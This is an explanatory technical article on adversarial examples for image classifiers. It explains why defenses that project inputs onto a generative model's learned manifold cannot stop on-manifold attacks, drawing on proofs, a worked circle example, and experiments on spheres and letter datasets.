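# On-manifold adversarial examples as a limit on defenses that project inputs onto learned data

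## Adversarial examples, the data manifold and defenses that project onto it

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel it, although its true label is clear. The usual small test case is MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 grayscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. An ordinary neural network labels about 99% of unseen MNIST images correctly. But if a faint, carefully chosen pattern is added to an image of a 7, the same network may label it a 3, while any person still reads a 7. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still consider the problem unsolved, with neural networks far less robust than human vision.

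The definition needs a limit on the change, because an attacker without one could draw a 3 over the 7, which would prove nothing. The altered image is x + δ, where x is the original and δ is the perturbation. The perturbation budget ε is the largest distance, in a stated norm, that the attacker may move the image, so ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The two most common norms in this literature are ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel, and ℓ2, the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 lets the attacker change all 784 pixels of a digit by up to 0.3 each. An ℓ2 budget of 1.5 is enough to turn two pixels from black to white, or to change every pixel by about 0.05. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 color photographs in ten classes, the most common choice is an ℓ∞ budget of 8 steps on the 0-to-255 color scale.

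A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers can't search every such perturbation, so they run strong attacks and count the images the classifier still gets right. As Salvatore and colleagues note, the published figure is therefore an upper bound, because an untried attack might fool the classifier on more images.

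Most of this work assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the network's architecture and weights and the details of any defense around it. This attacker can compute the gradient, which measures how fast the classifier's loss changes with each pixel, and shift every pixel in the direction that increases the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step, δ = ε · sign(∇J), where J is the loss on the true label. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

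The defenses also rely on the idea of a data manifold. A 28-by-28 grid filled with random gray values looks like static and essentially never like a digit. Real digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant, stroke width, loop size and crossbar length. The manifold hypothesis holds more generally that real data of a given kind lie on or near a low-dimensional set, called the data manifold, which is like a curved surface inside the huge space of possible inputs. Salvatore and colleagues roughly estimated its dimension for CIFAR-10. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, but the photographs of any one class have about 10 dimensions by one estimate and about 20 by another (the second method tends to underestimate).

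No one can write down the data manifold of handwritten digits, so a defense has to approximate it with a generative model, which learns from real images to imitate their distribution. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network, the generator G, turns a short vector of random numbers z, the latent code, into an image G(z). A second network is trained to distinguish these images from real ones, and the two train against each other. The set of all images that G can produce is the learned manifold. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, a 2026 paper on privacy attacks, calls it the "generator manifold" and distinguishes it from the data manifold. Defenders hope that the two sets nearly coincide, but nothing guarantees that they do.

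### The off-manifold hypothesis

A network that classifies handwritten digits well can still misclassify a 7 with faint noise added. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that such adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of very low probability, too rare to turn up in a test set but close to almost every image in it, much as there is a rational number arbitrarily close to any real number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that this analogy leaves the main question unanswered, which is why a trained network would learn such a strange decision rule.

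The early account described adversarial examples as pockets in the manifold, but the later off-manifold hypothesis places them outside it. According to this hypothesis, a classifier is trained only on images on the data manifold, and the attacker's perturbation pushes an image off it, where the classifier's answers are arbitrary. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) lists this as one of several competing explanations. It remains only that, but it is the one that suggests a defense.

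The best-known early evidence comes from Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*. They needed a way to say how probable an image is, and used a PixelCNN, a generative model that goes through an image pixel by pixel and predicts each value from the ones before it. Multiplying those predictions together gives a likelihood for the whole image. They trained the PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 photographs only, so it had no information about any attack or about the classifier under attack, a network with 92% accuracy on clean test images. Then they perturbed test images in five ways, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 out of 255:

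- random noise, as a baseline;
- FGSM;
- the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps;
- DeepFool, which treats the classifier as locally linear and heads for the nearest decision boundary;
- the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works.

The PixelCNN typically gave attacked images likelihoods several orders of magnitude lower than clean ones, though a person could barely see the difference. Song and colleagues turned this into a statistical test by ranking each new image's likelihood among those of the training images. Clean test images landed at all ranks about equally often, as expected if the PixelCNN has generalized. Images perturbed with noise, FGSM or the iterative method were concentrated at the lowest ranks. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner make smaller changes, and their images showed a weaker but still significant shift toward low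 ranks.

The drop in likelihood under attack establishes less than it may seem to. Random noise also lowered the likelihood, yet the classifier still got 87% of the noisy images right, compared with 15% under FGSM and 0% under the iterative method. Leaving the high-probability region therefore isn't enough to cause an error, and the direction of the change matters too. Song and colleagues attribute this to a bias that many neural networks share.

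The other reason is how the attacks search. They could move in any of 3,072 directions, and if real photographs fill only a few dozen dimensions, nearly every direction leads off the manifold. None of the attacks tried to keep the likelihood high, so they would be expected to return low-likelihood images whether or not the classifier also makes errors on the manifold. The experiment supports the claim that the adversarial examples found by ordinary attacks are mostly off the data manifold, and Song and colleagues hedge their hypothesis the same way, with the word "largely". That is weak assurance for a defense, because an attacker can pick the worst input available.

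### How the defenses work

If attacked images have left the data manifold, a defense can try to move them back onto it before classifying them. Purification means cleaning an input with a generative model before classification. A projection-based defense is a kind of purification that replaces the input with a nearby point on the learned manifold and classifies that point. Exact projection would return the nearest point on the manifold, but real defenses only approximate this.

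The standard example is Defense-GAN (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018), which was tested mainly on digits and small images of clothing. Given an input x, perturbed or not, it searches for the latent code z* whose generated image G(z*) is closest to x, minimizing the squared distance ‖G(z) − x‖². The search starts from a random code and takes L steps of gradient descent. Because it can get stuck in one of many local minima, it is run from R different random codes. The classifier then receives G(z*) instead of x. If x was a 7 with adversarial noise, the search should end on a clean 7 of about the same shape, because the generator was trained to produce digits without that noise.

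The defense's accuracy depends heavily on its settings. Against FGSM perturbations computed on a substitute network, with L = 100, the defended classifier got about 53% of digits right with one starting code and about 95% with twenty. With ten starting codes, going from 400 steps to 1,600 raised accuracy on clean digits from 98.7% to 99.6% but lowered it on attacked digits from 93.3% to 90.8%. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a search that fits the input too closely retains some of the adversarial noise. This is awkward for the theory behind the defense, because the generator can evidently reproduce part of the noise, at least on some digits, and a search that comes nearer to exact projection then protects less.

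Their formal argument has the same gap. It shows that a GAN with enough capacity, if its training converges to the true distribution, will in the limit reproduce real images almost perfectly, so projection should not harm clean digits. They give no corresponding result for attacked digits. They only hypothesize that projection removes the adversarial noise, based on the idea that the noise follows a different distribution from the training images.

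Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, describe nearly the same procedure under the name invert-and-classify (INC), with one extra step:

1. Search for the latent code z* whose image G(z*) is closest to x.
2. If the distance ‖G(z*) − x‖ is still at least some threshold η, reject x as unnatural.
3. Otherwise, classify G(z*).

They set up INC as a target for their own attack and don't recommend it. The rejection step has a counterpart in Defense-GAN, where Samangouei and colleagues propose using the distance between an image and its projection to detect attacks, reasoning that clean digits should lie closer to the learned manifold than attacked ones. Detection becomes less reliable as ε shrinks, and for very small perturbations it can catch attacks only by also flagging many clean images.

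PixelDefend uses a PixelCNN, which has no latent code to search and assigns some probability to every possible image. There is therefore no sharp set of outputs to project onto, and the model's high-probability region serves as the learned manifold. The defense looks for the most probable image within a small ℓ∞ distance of the input, which Song and colleagues set at 16 out of 255 for CIFAR-10. Finding that image exactly is computationally intractable, so PixelDefend uses a greedy procedure. It goes through the image row by row and, for each color value of each pixel, picks the most probable value under the PixelCNN within the allowed distance of the original. The small distance is meant to preserve the label. If very large changes were allowed, every input would move toward the single most probable image, and the classifier could no longer tell the inputs apart.

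More recent purifiers use diffusion models, which are generative models trained to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) add enough random noise to the input to hide the attacker's perturbation but not the image's content, then run the denoising process to recover a clean image.

### Why the idea appealed

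Much of the appeal of purification is practical. The main alternative, adversarial training, teaches a network to classify adversarial examples correctly. It takes more computation than ordinary training, and most versions protect only against the kind of attack used in training. In a stark case from the experiments of Samangouei and colleagues, a digit classifier adversarially trained on FGSM examples had 65% accuracy under FGSM and 8% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, while the same architecture behind Defense-GAN scored about 99% under both. A purifier can be placed in front of an existing classifier without retraining it, and its generative model learns only from clean images, so the defender doesn't have to guess the attack in advance. Purifiers also combine with other defenses. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, PixelDefend raised accuracy under the strongest attack tested from 0% to 46%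 for a plain network and from 0% to 69% for one with FGSM adversarial training.

The purifiers also looked hard to attack. A white-box attacker wants the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the input, and in Defense-GAN that gradient must pass back through all L sequential steps of the search. Samangouei and colleagues count this among the defense's advantages. Song and colleagues tried the equivalent attack on PixelDefend by writing out the whole purification process as one very deep network. The gradients vanished on the way back, and the attack took about ten hours to produce 100 images, none of which fooled the defense. Song and colleagues also argued that fooling the generative model and the classifier at once should be difficult because the two are trained separately, so changes that make an image more probable have little to do with changes that make the classifier err.

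However, a gradient that is hard to compute is poor evidence that a defense is safe. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defenses from a single conference and found that seven, including PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, owed some of their apparent strength to gradients that were missing, misleading or too noisy to follow. This problem, called gradient masking, blocks the attacker's usual search but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. Robust accuracy therefore looks high until someone finds another way to search, as attackers later did for both PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. One warning sign is the failure of an attack with no limit on distance. Such an attack should succeed every time, since it may turn the 7 into a 3 outright, yet the unlimited attack reported in the Defense-GAN paper caused errors on at most 30% of digits.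 Athalye and colleagues took this to mean that the gradients were broken. Gradient masking, which makes adversarial examples harder to find, is separate from the weakness at issue here. A defense without gradient masking could still fail if projection leaves an adversarial example unchanged.

That possibility depends on where the classifier's errors are. Projection helps with a perturbed 7 because the image is off the manifold and projection moves it back. If a misclassified input is already on the manifold, projection leaves it unchanged, and the classifier still gets it wrong.

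## What exact projection can and cannot do: the argument

Exact projection leaves an adversarial example unchanged if it lies on the manifold. Let M be the manifold and P(x′) the point of M nearest to x′. If x′ lies on M, then P(x′) = x′, because x′ is the only point at distance zero from itself. The defended classifier computes f(P(x′)), which then equals f(x′), so it makes the same mistake as f.

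An on-manifold adversarial example already lies on the manifold the defense projects onto, so exact projection returns it unchanged. In practice, that manifold is the learned one. Athalye and colleagues used this argument against an idealized Defense-GAN by searching for adversarial examples of the form G(z), which a perfect projector would leave as they were. The attacker can then omit the projection step from the gradient computation, avoiding the obstacle that made these defenses look hard to attack.

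The proof works for any norm, any budget and any classifier, but it requires every input to have a nearest point on M. Such a point always exists if M is compact, meaning closed and bounded (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2022, *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*). The nearest point may not be unique (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018, *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*). For example, the center of a circle is equally far from every point on it. A projector needs a rule for such ties, but they never arise for inputs already on M. The proof does not establish whether on-manifold adversarial examples exist, which depends on the classifier and the data.

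### The 2ε guarantee

Projection does help with any input off the manifold, and a second short proof shows how much. The attacker moves a clean image x on M to x′, at most ε away.

1. Since x is itself a point of M, the nearest point to x′ is at least as close as x is: ‖P(x′) − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.
2. By the triangle inequality, ‖P(x′) − x‖ ≤ ‖P(x′) − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ 2ε.

The attacker may choose any point within ε of x in the whole input space, but the classifier receives only points of M within 2ε of x. If f labels all of those correctly, no attack on x succeeds. Projection therefore reduces the problem from the whole input space to the manifold, but doubles the perturbation budget.

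Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved the same fact as a theorem about two distances. The in-distribution robustness of an image is the distance to the nearest image on the generator's manifold that f labels differently. Its unconstrained robustness is the distance to the nearest such image anywhere in the input space, so it can't be larger. They proved that if exact projection is placed in front of f, the unconstrained robustness of the combination is at least half the in-distribution robustness of f. Since projection changes nothing on the manifold, the combination has the same error rate there as f. Both distances measure changes of label, not mistakes, so a useless classifier that labels every image "7" would be perfectly robust by this measure.

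The projector and the budget must use the same norm, a condition that is easy to overlook. Defense-GAN minimizes the ℓ2 distance, while many attacks have an ℓ∞ budget. On a 784-pixel digit, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, so the guarantee requires f to be right at every point of the manifold within 16.8 of the clean image. An all-black image and an all-white one are only 28 apart, so that radius covers almost the whole manifold.

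The factor of two is a worst case. If M is flat, projection never increases distances, so P(x′) is within ε of x. Chen and colleagues split the perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. Exact projection onto a flat manifold removes the perpendicular part and leaves the part along the manifold unchanged. Their own defense penalizes large corrections, so it removes only some of the perpendicular part. In the simplest linear case they analyze, no penalty setting changes the part along the manifold.

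The gain from deleting the off-manifold part can still be large. Chen and colleagues consider data in a flat r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space and a linear classifier with a randomly oriented boundary. On average, the distance to the boundary through the whole space is at most √(r/d) times the distance along the subspace. For 3,072 pixel values and a 20-dimensional subspace, this bound is about 8%. Real photographs don't lie in a flat subspace, but the calculation explains why an attacker who can leave the manifold can succeed with a much smaller perturbation than one who can't. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) builds on this gain with a certified (mathematically guaranteed) defense that projects inputs onto a low-dimensional approximation of the data manifold.

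*A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which exact projection would remove every adversarial example. The data manifold is a line segment in the plane. All its points have the same label, and the classifier labels them correctly. Above and below the segment, the decision boundary is mostly out of the attacker's reach, but it dips close to the segment at many narrow, evenly spread places. An attacker who moves straight up from a random data point almost never hits a dip, but one who moves diagonally almost always can, so nearly every point has an adversarial example. Exact projection would return every attacked point to the segment, where the classifier is correct.

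### A worked example on the circle

Let the data manifold be the unit circle. One class occupies the arc up to an angle of 0.5 radians, where the other class begins. The classes also meet on the far side of the circle, too far away to matter here. The classifier wrongly places the 0.5 boundary at 0.15 radians. The clean input x is at angle 0, the point (1, 0), and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of ε = 0.2.

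Suppose the attacker moves x straight outward to (1.2, 0), where the classifier gives the wrong label. The nearest point on the circle is (1, 0), so projection returns x and the defended classifier gives the correct label.

Suppose instead that the attacker moves x along the circle to angle 0.18. The straight-line distance is 2 sin(0.09) = 0.1798, which is within the budget. The new point is on the circle, so projection does not move it. Its true class is unchanged because 0.18 is less than 0.5, but it is past the classifier's boundary at 0.15, so the defended classifier misclassifies it.

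The budget also limits how far the attacker can move the projected point. No point within 0.2 of x projects to an angle beyond arcsin(0.2) = 0.201. If the classifier's boundary were at an angle of 0.25, it would still be badly misplaced, but the defense would hold for this x. The general 2ε bound is looser and guarantees this only if the boundary is beyond 0.403. At larger budgets, the projected point can reach the 2ε limit. With ε = 1, the attacker can move x to the center, where every point of the circle is equally near. Depending on how ties are broken, the projection can then return (−1, 0), which is exactly 2ε from x.

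The misclassified point at 0.18 is an ordinary error on real data. The classifier is wrong on the entire arc from 0.15 to 0.5, even without an attacker. If real data seldom fall there, its test accuracy will still be high, but an attacker can deliberately choose points on that arc.

### The defenders' best case

The defense works perfectly if f labels every point of the data manifold correctly and any two classes are more than 2ε apart. If x belongs to one class and x′ is within ε of x, then every point of another class is more than 2ε from x and therefore more than ε from x′. Since x is within ε of x′, the manifold point nearest to x′ must belong to the same class as x, and f labels it correctly.

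*On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) describes the reasoning behind these defenses in much this way. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that adversarial examples arise naturally even when f makes no error on the manifold. A low-dimensional manifold takes up no volume in the input space, but the set of points within ε of it has the full dimension of that space. A classifier can therefore be right on the whole manifold and still be wrong on much of the region around it, and the more directions lead off the manifold, the more room there is for error.

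With a perfect f, exact projection is equivalent to labeling each input by the class whose manifold is nearest. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that this rule is fully accurate and robust up to a distance r whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. A defender who knew exactly where each class lay could apply the rule without a neural network. The ideal defense is therefore robust because it uses complete knowledge of the data, which training a generator on samples doesn't provide.

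Yang and colleagues also measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. For each training image, they found the ℓ∞ distance to the closest training image with a different label, after setting aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. The smallest such distances, with the budget ε they took as typical in parentheses, were 0.737 for MNIST (0.1), 0.212 for CIFAR-10 (0.031), 0.094 for the house numbers in SVHN (0.031), and 0.180 for a subset of ImageNet (0.005). In every case the classes were more than 2ε apart, and for MNIST this would be true even at a budget of 0.3.

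These are distances between images in a finite collection, and as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the full classes may be closer together. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) goes further, calling it quite possible that in high dimensions the distance from the data to the ideal boundary between classes is extremely small. The ℓ∞ measurements are also of little use for judging a defense that projects in ℓ2. Still, for the standard datasets, class separation looks like the easier of the two conditions to meet.

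Existing classifiers do not meet the other condition, that f makes no error on the data manifold. The CIFAR-10 network in the PixelDefend experiments mislabeled 8% of clean test photographs, and exact projection onto the data manifold would leave all of them mislabeled. An attacker cares how close such errors are to images the classifier gets right, and they can be very close. For data on two concentric spheres in many dimensions, a theorem shows that even a tiny error rate puts an error near a typical correctly labeled point.

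### A limit for smooth generators

By the 2ε guarantee, a defended classifier is about as robust as f is on the manifold. Fawzi and colleagues proved that no classifier can exceed a certain robustness there if the images come from a smooth generator. They make three assumptions:

- Each image is g(z), where the latent code z consists of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. The generator describes the data exactly, so the learned manifold and the data manifold are the same.
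- The generator is smooth, in that moving the code by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t. (The theorem also covers a more general kind of smoothness, which allows for data in separate pieces.)
- The classifier gives no label to more than half of the images.

The share of images whose label changes within a distance η along the manifold is then at least 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2). For η = 2L, this lower bound is 83%.

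The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds in any number of dimensions. If a set of codes has at least half of the total probability, then the codes within distance 2 of that set have at least 97.7% of the probability. The codes whose images f does not label as a 7 have at least half of the probability, so at most 2.3% of all codes are farther than 2 from them. Unless 7s are very rare, most codes for a 7 are therefore within 2 of a code with another label. By smoothness, the images of two such codes are at most 2L apart.

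Whether 2L is a small distance depends on d. If the images are scaled to have the same average length as the codes, that length is at least √(d − 1). With L = 1 and d = 100, a perturbation of 2L is about 20% of the length of an image, which a person might well notice. With d = 10,000, it is about 2%. The limit also applies to projection-based defenses, since projection doesn't change any label on the manifold. When the generator is only approximate, the limit still holds in a weaker form, in which the bound on average robustness grows by δ, the average distance the generated images would have to move to match the real distribution.

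A changed label may be correct, however, because the nearby image may really belong to another class. If f is perfect, the theorem implies that most images are close to a true member of another class, so the class separation in the defenders' best case fails. So if d is large and L is small, either the classifier makes errors near most images or the classes nearly touch. Fawzi and colleagues also note that the theorem covers human vision, so if small perturbations really don't fool people, smooth generators with very many latent dimensions can't be good models of natural images.

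Their measurements suggest that real networks fall far short of this limit. They trained a GAN with d = 100 on CIFAR-10 and expressed all distances as fractions of the typical length of an image. The theorem implies that at least a quarter of generated images must change label within a distance of 0.10. They then attacked a Wide ResNet, a standard network, with 3.9% test error. The attack changed the labels of a quarter of the images within 0.0059 when it stayed on the learned manifold, and within 0.0002 when it could leave it. Exact projection would raise the off-manifold distance to about half the on-manifold distance, roughly a fifteenfold gain. But moving along the manifold by about 0.6% of an image's typical length would still change the defended network's answer on a quarter of generated images. Adversarial training raised the distances to 0.0083 on the manifold and 0.0020 off it, still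 far below 0.10.

Some of the gap between measured robustness and the theorem's limit may exist because the theorem's bound is loose, since Fawzi and colleagues think their smoothness estimate is conservative. In *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020), classifiers trained to be robust came much closer to a similar limit on the manifold than off it.

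### Four ways the defense can fail

The argument so far assumed exact projection onto the true data manifold. A real defense has an imperfect classifier, generator and search, and it can fail in four separate ways, which the circle illustrates.

- The classifier errs on real data. Its boundary is at 0.15 instead of 0.5, and the attacker slides x to 0.18.
- The learned manifold contains points that are not data. Suppose the generator also produces a short spur running outward from (1, 0) to (1.2, 0). The attacked point (1.2, 0) is now on the learned manifold and stays put, and the classifier, which never saw data there, may give any answer.
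- The learned manifold omits real data. Suppose the generator can't produce the arc from 0.3 to 0.52. A clean input at 0.45 then moves to 0.52, which belongs to the other class, and even a perfect classifier returns the wrong label for it. No attacker is needed.
- The projector does not find the nearest point. Given x at angle 0, a search that started far away might stop early at 0.6, again in the other class.

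Both failures of the learned manifold are distribution gaps, where the generator either puts probability where the real data have none or puts none where real data exist. Jang and colleagues prove that one kind is unavoidable when the data fall into more separate pieces than the latent distribution has components. Jalal and colleagues account for omitted data with η, the distance of real images from the learned manifold, which enters their bound of 2η + ε for INC.

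In the table, a perfect generator is one whose learned manifold equals the data manifold, and a perfect classifier is one that classifies all real data correctly.

| Failure | With a perfect generator | With a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier errs on real data | Remains | Disappears |
| Learned manifold contains points that are not data | Disappears | Remains |
| Learned manifold omits real data | Disappears | Remains |
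| Projector misses the nearest point | Remains | Remains |

The classifier's errors on real data therefore have to be fixed separately from the generator's errors, which are producing unrealistic data or omitting some real data. Finding a misclassified G(z) doesn't by itself show which model is at fault, because G(z) might be a realistic digit that the classifier gets wrong or an image unlike any real digit.

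An inexact projector can hurt or help the defense. If it returns a point that is s farther from x′ than the nearest point on the learned manifold, the guarantee weakens from 2ε to 2ε + s. But it may also move an input that was already on the manifold, which breaks the fixed-point argument. Athalye and colleagues found on-manifold adversarial examples that would have defeated a perfect projector, but Defense-GAN's actual search often moved them to other images that the classifier got right, so they had to design a second attack aimed at the search.

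## Experiments where the true data manifold is known

With real photographs, no one can check whether an altered image is still on the data manifold. Three groups avoided this problem by generating their own data from a known rule. An attack can then search the true manifold, and any error it finds comes from the classifier, since no imperfect generator is involved.

### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses points in 500 dimensions. Half of the points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, and the other half over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same center. The classifier has to identify which sphere a point belongs to. A simple rule that compares the point's distance from the origin with any threshold between 1 and 1.3 classifies every point correctly.

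The attack by Gilmer and colleagues starts at a correctly classified point and takes up to 1,000 small steps in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. These steps would normally move the point off the sphere, so the attack rescales it to its original length after each one. Every point it reaches is therefore valid data with the same true label as the starting point. They stopped the attack at the first misclassified point to find errors near the start.

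An ordinary network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new random points. Yet the attack found errors on the spheres. On the inner sphere, the mean distance from a random point to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. A typical data point is therefore much closer to an error than to any other point in a large sample.

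A simpler network shows how this can happen. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, it assigns a point z to the inner sphere if Σ αᵢzᵢ² is less than 1, where the 500 coefficients αᵢ are learned. The network is right everywhere on both spheres only if every coefficient is between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. If one coefficient is 1.2, the point at distance 1 along that axis has a sum of 1.2, so the network assigns it to the outer sphere even though it belongs to the inner one. A random point has a little of its length along each of the 500 axes, so coefficients that are too high and too low largely cancel out in the sum.

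After the network trained on a million points, 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the correct range, although Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. With unlimited fresh data, the same network learned all 500 coefficients correctly and made no errors on either sphere. Errors on the manifold are therefore avoidable even in 500 dimensions, at least for a network whose form suits the task. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to build a near-perfect classifier for the spheres, which needs only a modest number of training points and tolerates perturbations up to an eighth of the gap between the spheres.

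Ordinary training doesn't reliably find or keep such solutions. When Gilmer and colleagues started the ellipsoid network with correct coefficients and trained it further, the average loss kept falling, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. The average depends almost entirely on typical points, so training can lower it while raising the loss on rare worst-case points.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an even simpler example. Its classifier ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates and calculates a point's length from the other 490. The classifier is nearly 100% accurate on test data, but an attacker can move any point on the outer sphere along that sphere, increasing the size of the ignored coordinates and shrinking the others, until the classifier assigns the point to the inner sphere.

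The results depend heavily on dimension. Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training in 10 to 100 dimensions, and below 100 their attack eventually found no errors. The mean distance to the nearest error was about 0.7 in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.18 in 500. A failed search doesn't prove that there are no errors. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, builds a general theory on this distinction between the part of the manifold where a small perturbation can change the classifier's answer and the part where a given attack can do so. Still, the same attack succeeded easily in 500 dimensions, so its failure below 100 is some evidence that errors there are rarer or farther away.

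### A theorem about the spheres

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that a small error rate is enough to put an error near most points, whatever the classifier. Let E be the set of misclassified points on the inner sphere, p the accuracy there (at least one half), and d(E) the average distance from a random point of the sphere to E. In n dimensions,

d(E) ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(p)/√n),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The proof has three steps:

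1. Of all error sets of a given size, the one farthest from the average point is a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off the sphere. This is a known isoperimetric result.
2. In high dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√n. A cap containing a share 1 − p of the sphere therefore begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n above the center.
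3. Most points have a height close to zero, so their distance from the cap is about the same as the height at which it begins.

For n = 500, √n is 22.4. At an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the average distance is at most about 0.10. At one error in ten million points, Φ⁻¹ is 5.20 and the limit is about 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore only slightly more than doubles the limit. The O allows for a constant factor, but simulations with actual caps came close to the formula without one. The network with no errors in 20 million samples had its nearest errors at 0.18, not far below the theorem's limit. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 more networks, using three designs and various amounts of data. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distances were also close to the limit.

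The spheres are 0.3 apart, so if the perturbation is smaller than 0.15, exact projection always returns the input to the correct sphere, at most slightly more than 0.15 from the original point. If the nearest error is 0.18 away, the defense works. But by the theorem, the average distance to an error is below 0.15 for any classifier that gets more than about one point in 2,500 wrong. A classifier with 99.9% accuracy on the inner sphere would therefore have errors close enough for an attack to reach from many points, even with exact projection.

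The theorem doesn't apply directly to images of digits, because they aren't spread evenly in all directions like points on a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that contained 1% of MNIST digits but lay at an average distance of 6.6 from them, by cutting across the direction in which digits vary most. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. These distances are measured through the whole image space, so the nearest errors may well be off the manifold. The geometry of digits would evidently allow much more robustness at the same error rate, so defenders have more reason for hope with digits than with spheres.

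### Letters with known generating rules

On the spheres, an attack that preserves a point's distance from the origin also preserves its true label. With images, moving along the manifold can turn one letter into another. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) therefore defines on-manifold adversarial examples using the true data distribution. If x has the label y, the altered image x̃ counts only if the classifier gives it another label while y remains its most probable label under that distribution, meaning p(y|x̃) > p(y′|x̃) for every other label y′.

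Two classes of one point each, at 0 and at ε, illustrate the condition. An attacker with budget ε can move either point onto the other, but the moved point then belongs to the other class. A classifier that changes its answer is therefore correct, and the attack does not rule out a robust classifier.

The FONTS dataset consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated, in images of 28 by 28 pixels. The program that draws the letters is differentiable, so an attack can compute how each drawing parameter affects the classifier's loss. This program replaces the generator, and its outputs are the data manifold by definition.

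Stutz and colleagues first ran an ordinary attack on FONTS, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and projected the resulting adversarial examples onto the manifold. The projection was almost always the original test image. Each adversarial example was about as far from the manifold as from its original image, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. They found the same on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image by a flat space through its 50 nearest neighbors.

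A well-trained classifier has almost no loss on the data around x, so moving a short way along the manifold hardly changes the loss. The gradient therefore has almost no component along the manifold, and an attack that follows it leaves the manifold at nearly a right angle.

This is close to the strongest evidence for projection that ordinary attacks could provide, since an exact projector would have undone nearly all of them. However, the search for the nearest FONTS image kept the letter and typeface of the original, so it could not have returned the wrong letter. A real defense would not know the letter or typeface. The attack was also not designed to survive projection.

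The other attack by Stutz and colleagues tries only images on the manifold. It takes the latent code z of an image and looks for a shift ζ, with no entry larger than 0.3, that maximizes the classifier's loss on the image generated from z + ζ. To preserve the true label, they used a separate generator for each class, so an attack on an A can produce only As. Besides FONTS and EMNIST, they attacked classifiers for Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CelebA (photographs of faces, labeled male or female). For the three real datasets (EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA), the generators were VAE-GANs, which combine a GAN with an encoder that turns an image into a latent code. On these datasets, the attack searched the learned manifold.

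The attack succeeded on all four datasets, but on-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones and usually changed the pixels more. On FONTS, they look like the same letter at another angle or size. On EMNIST, one attack removed the tail of an 8, and on Fashion-MNIST, another removed the collar of a pullover. The FONTS examples are certain to be on the data manifold, while the others are on the learned manifold only, and most of the CelebA examples don't look very realistic.

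*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reports a similar contrast on CIFAR-10, using a local flat approximation of the manifold. Attacks restricted to directions off the manifold needed much smaller perturbations than attacks restricted to directions along it. The perturbations along the manifold were visually meaningful, such as one that turned a plane into a bird. Stutz and colleagues needed a condition on the true label because classifying such an image as a bird is no longer clearly an error.

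### Test error and on-manifold training

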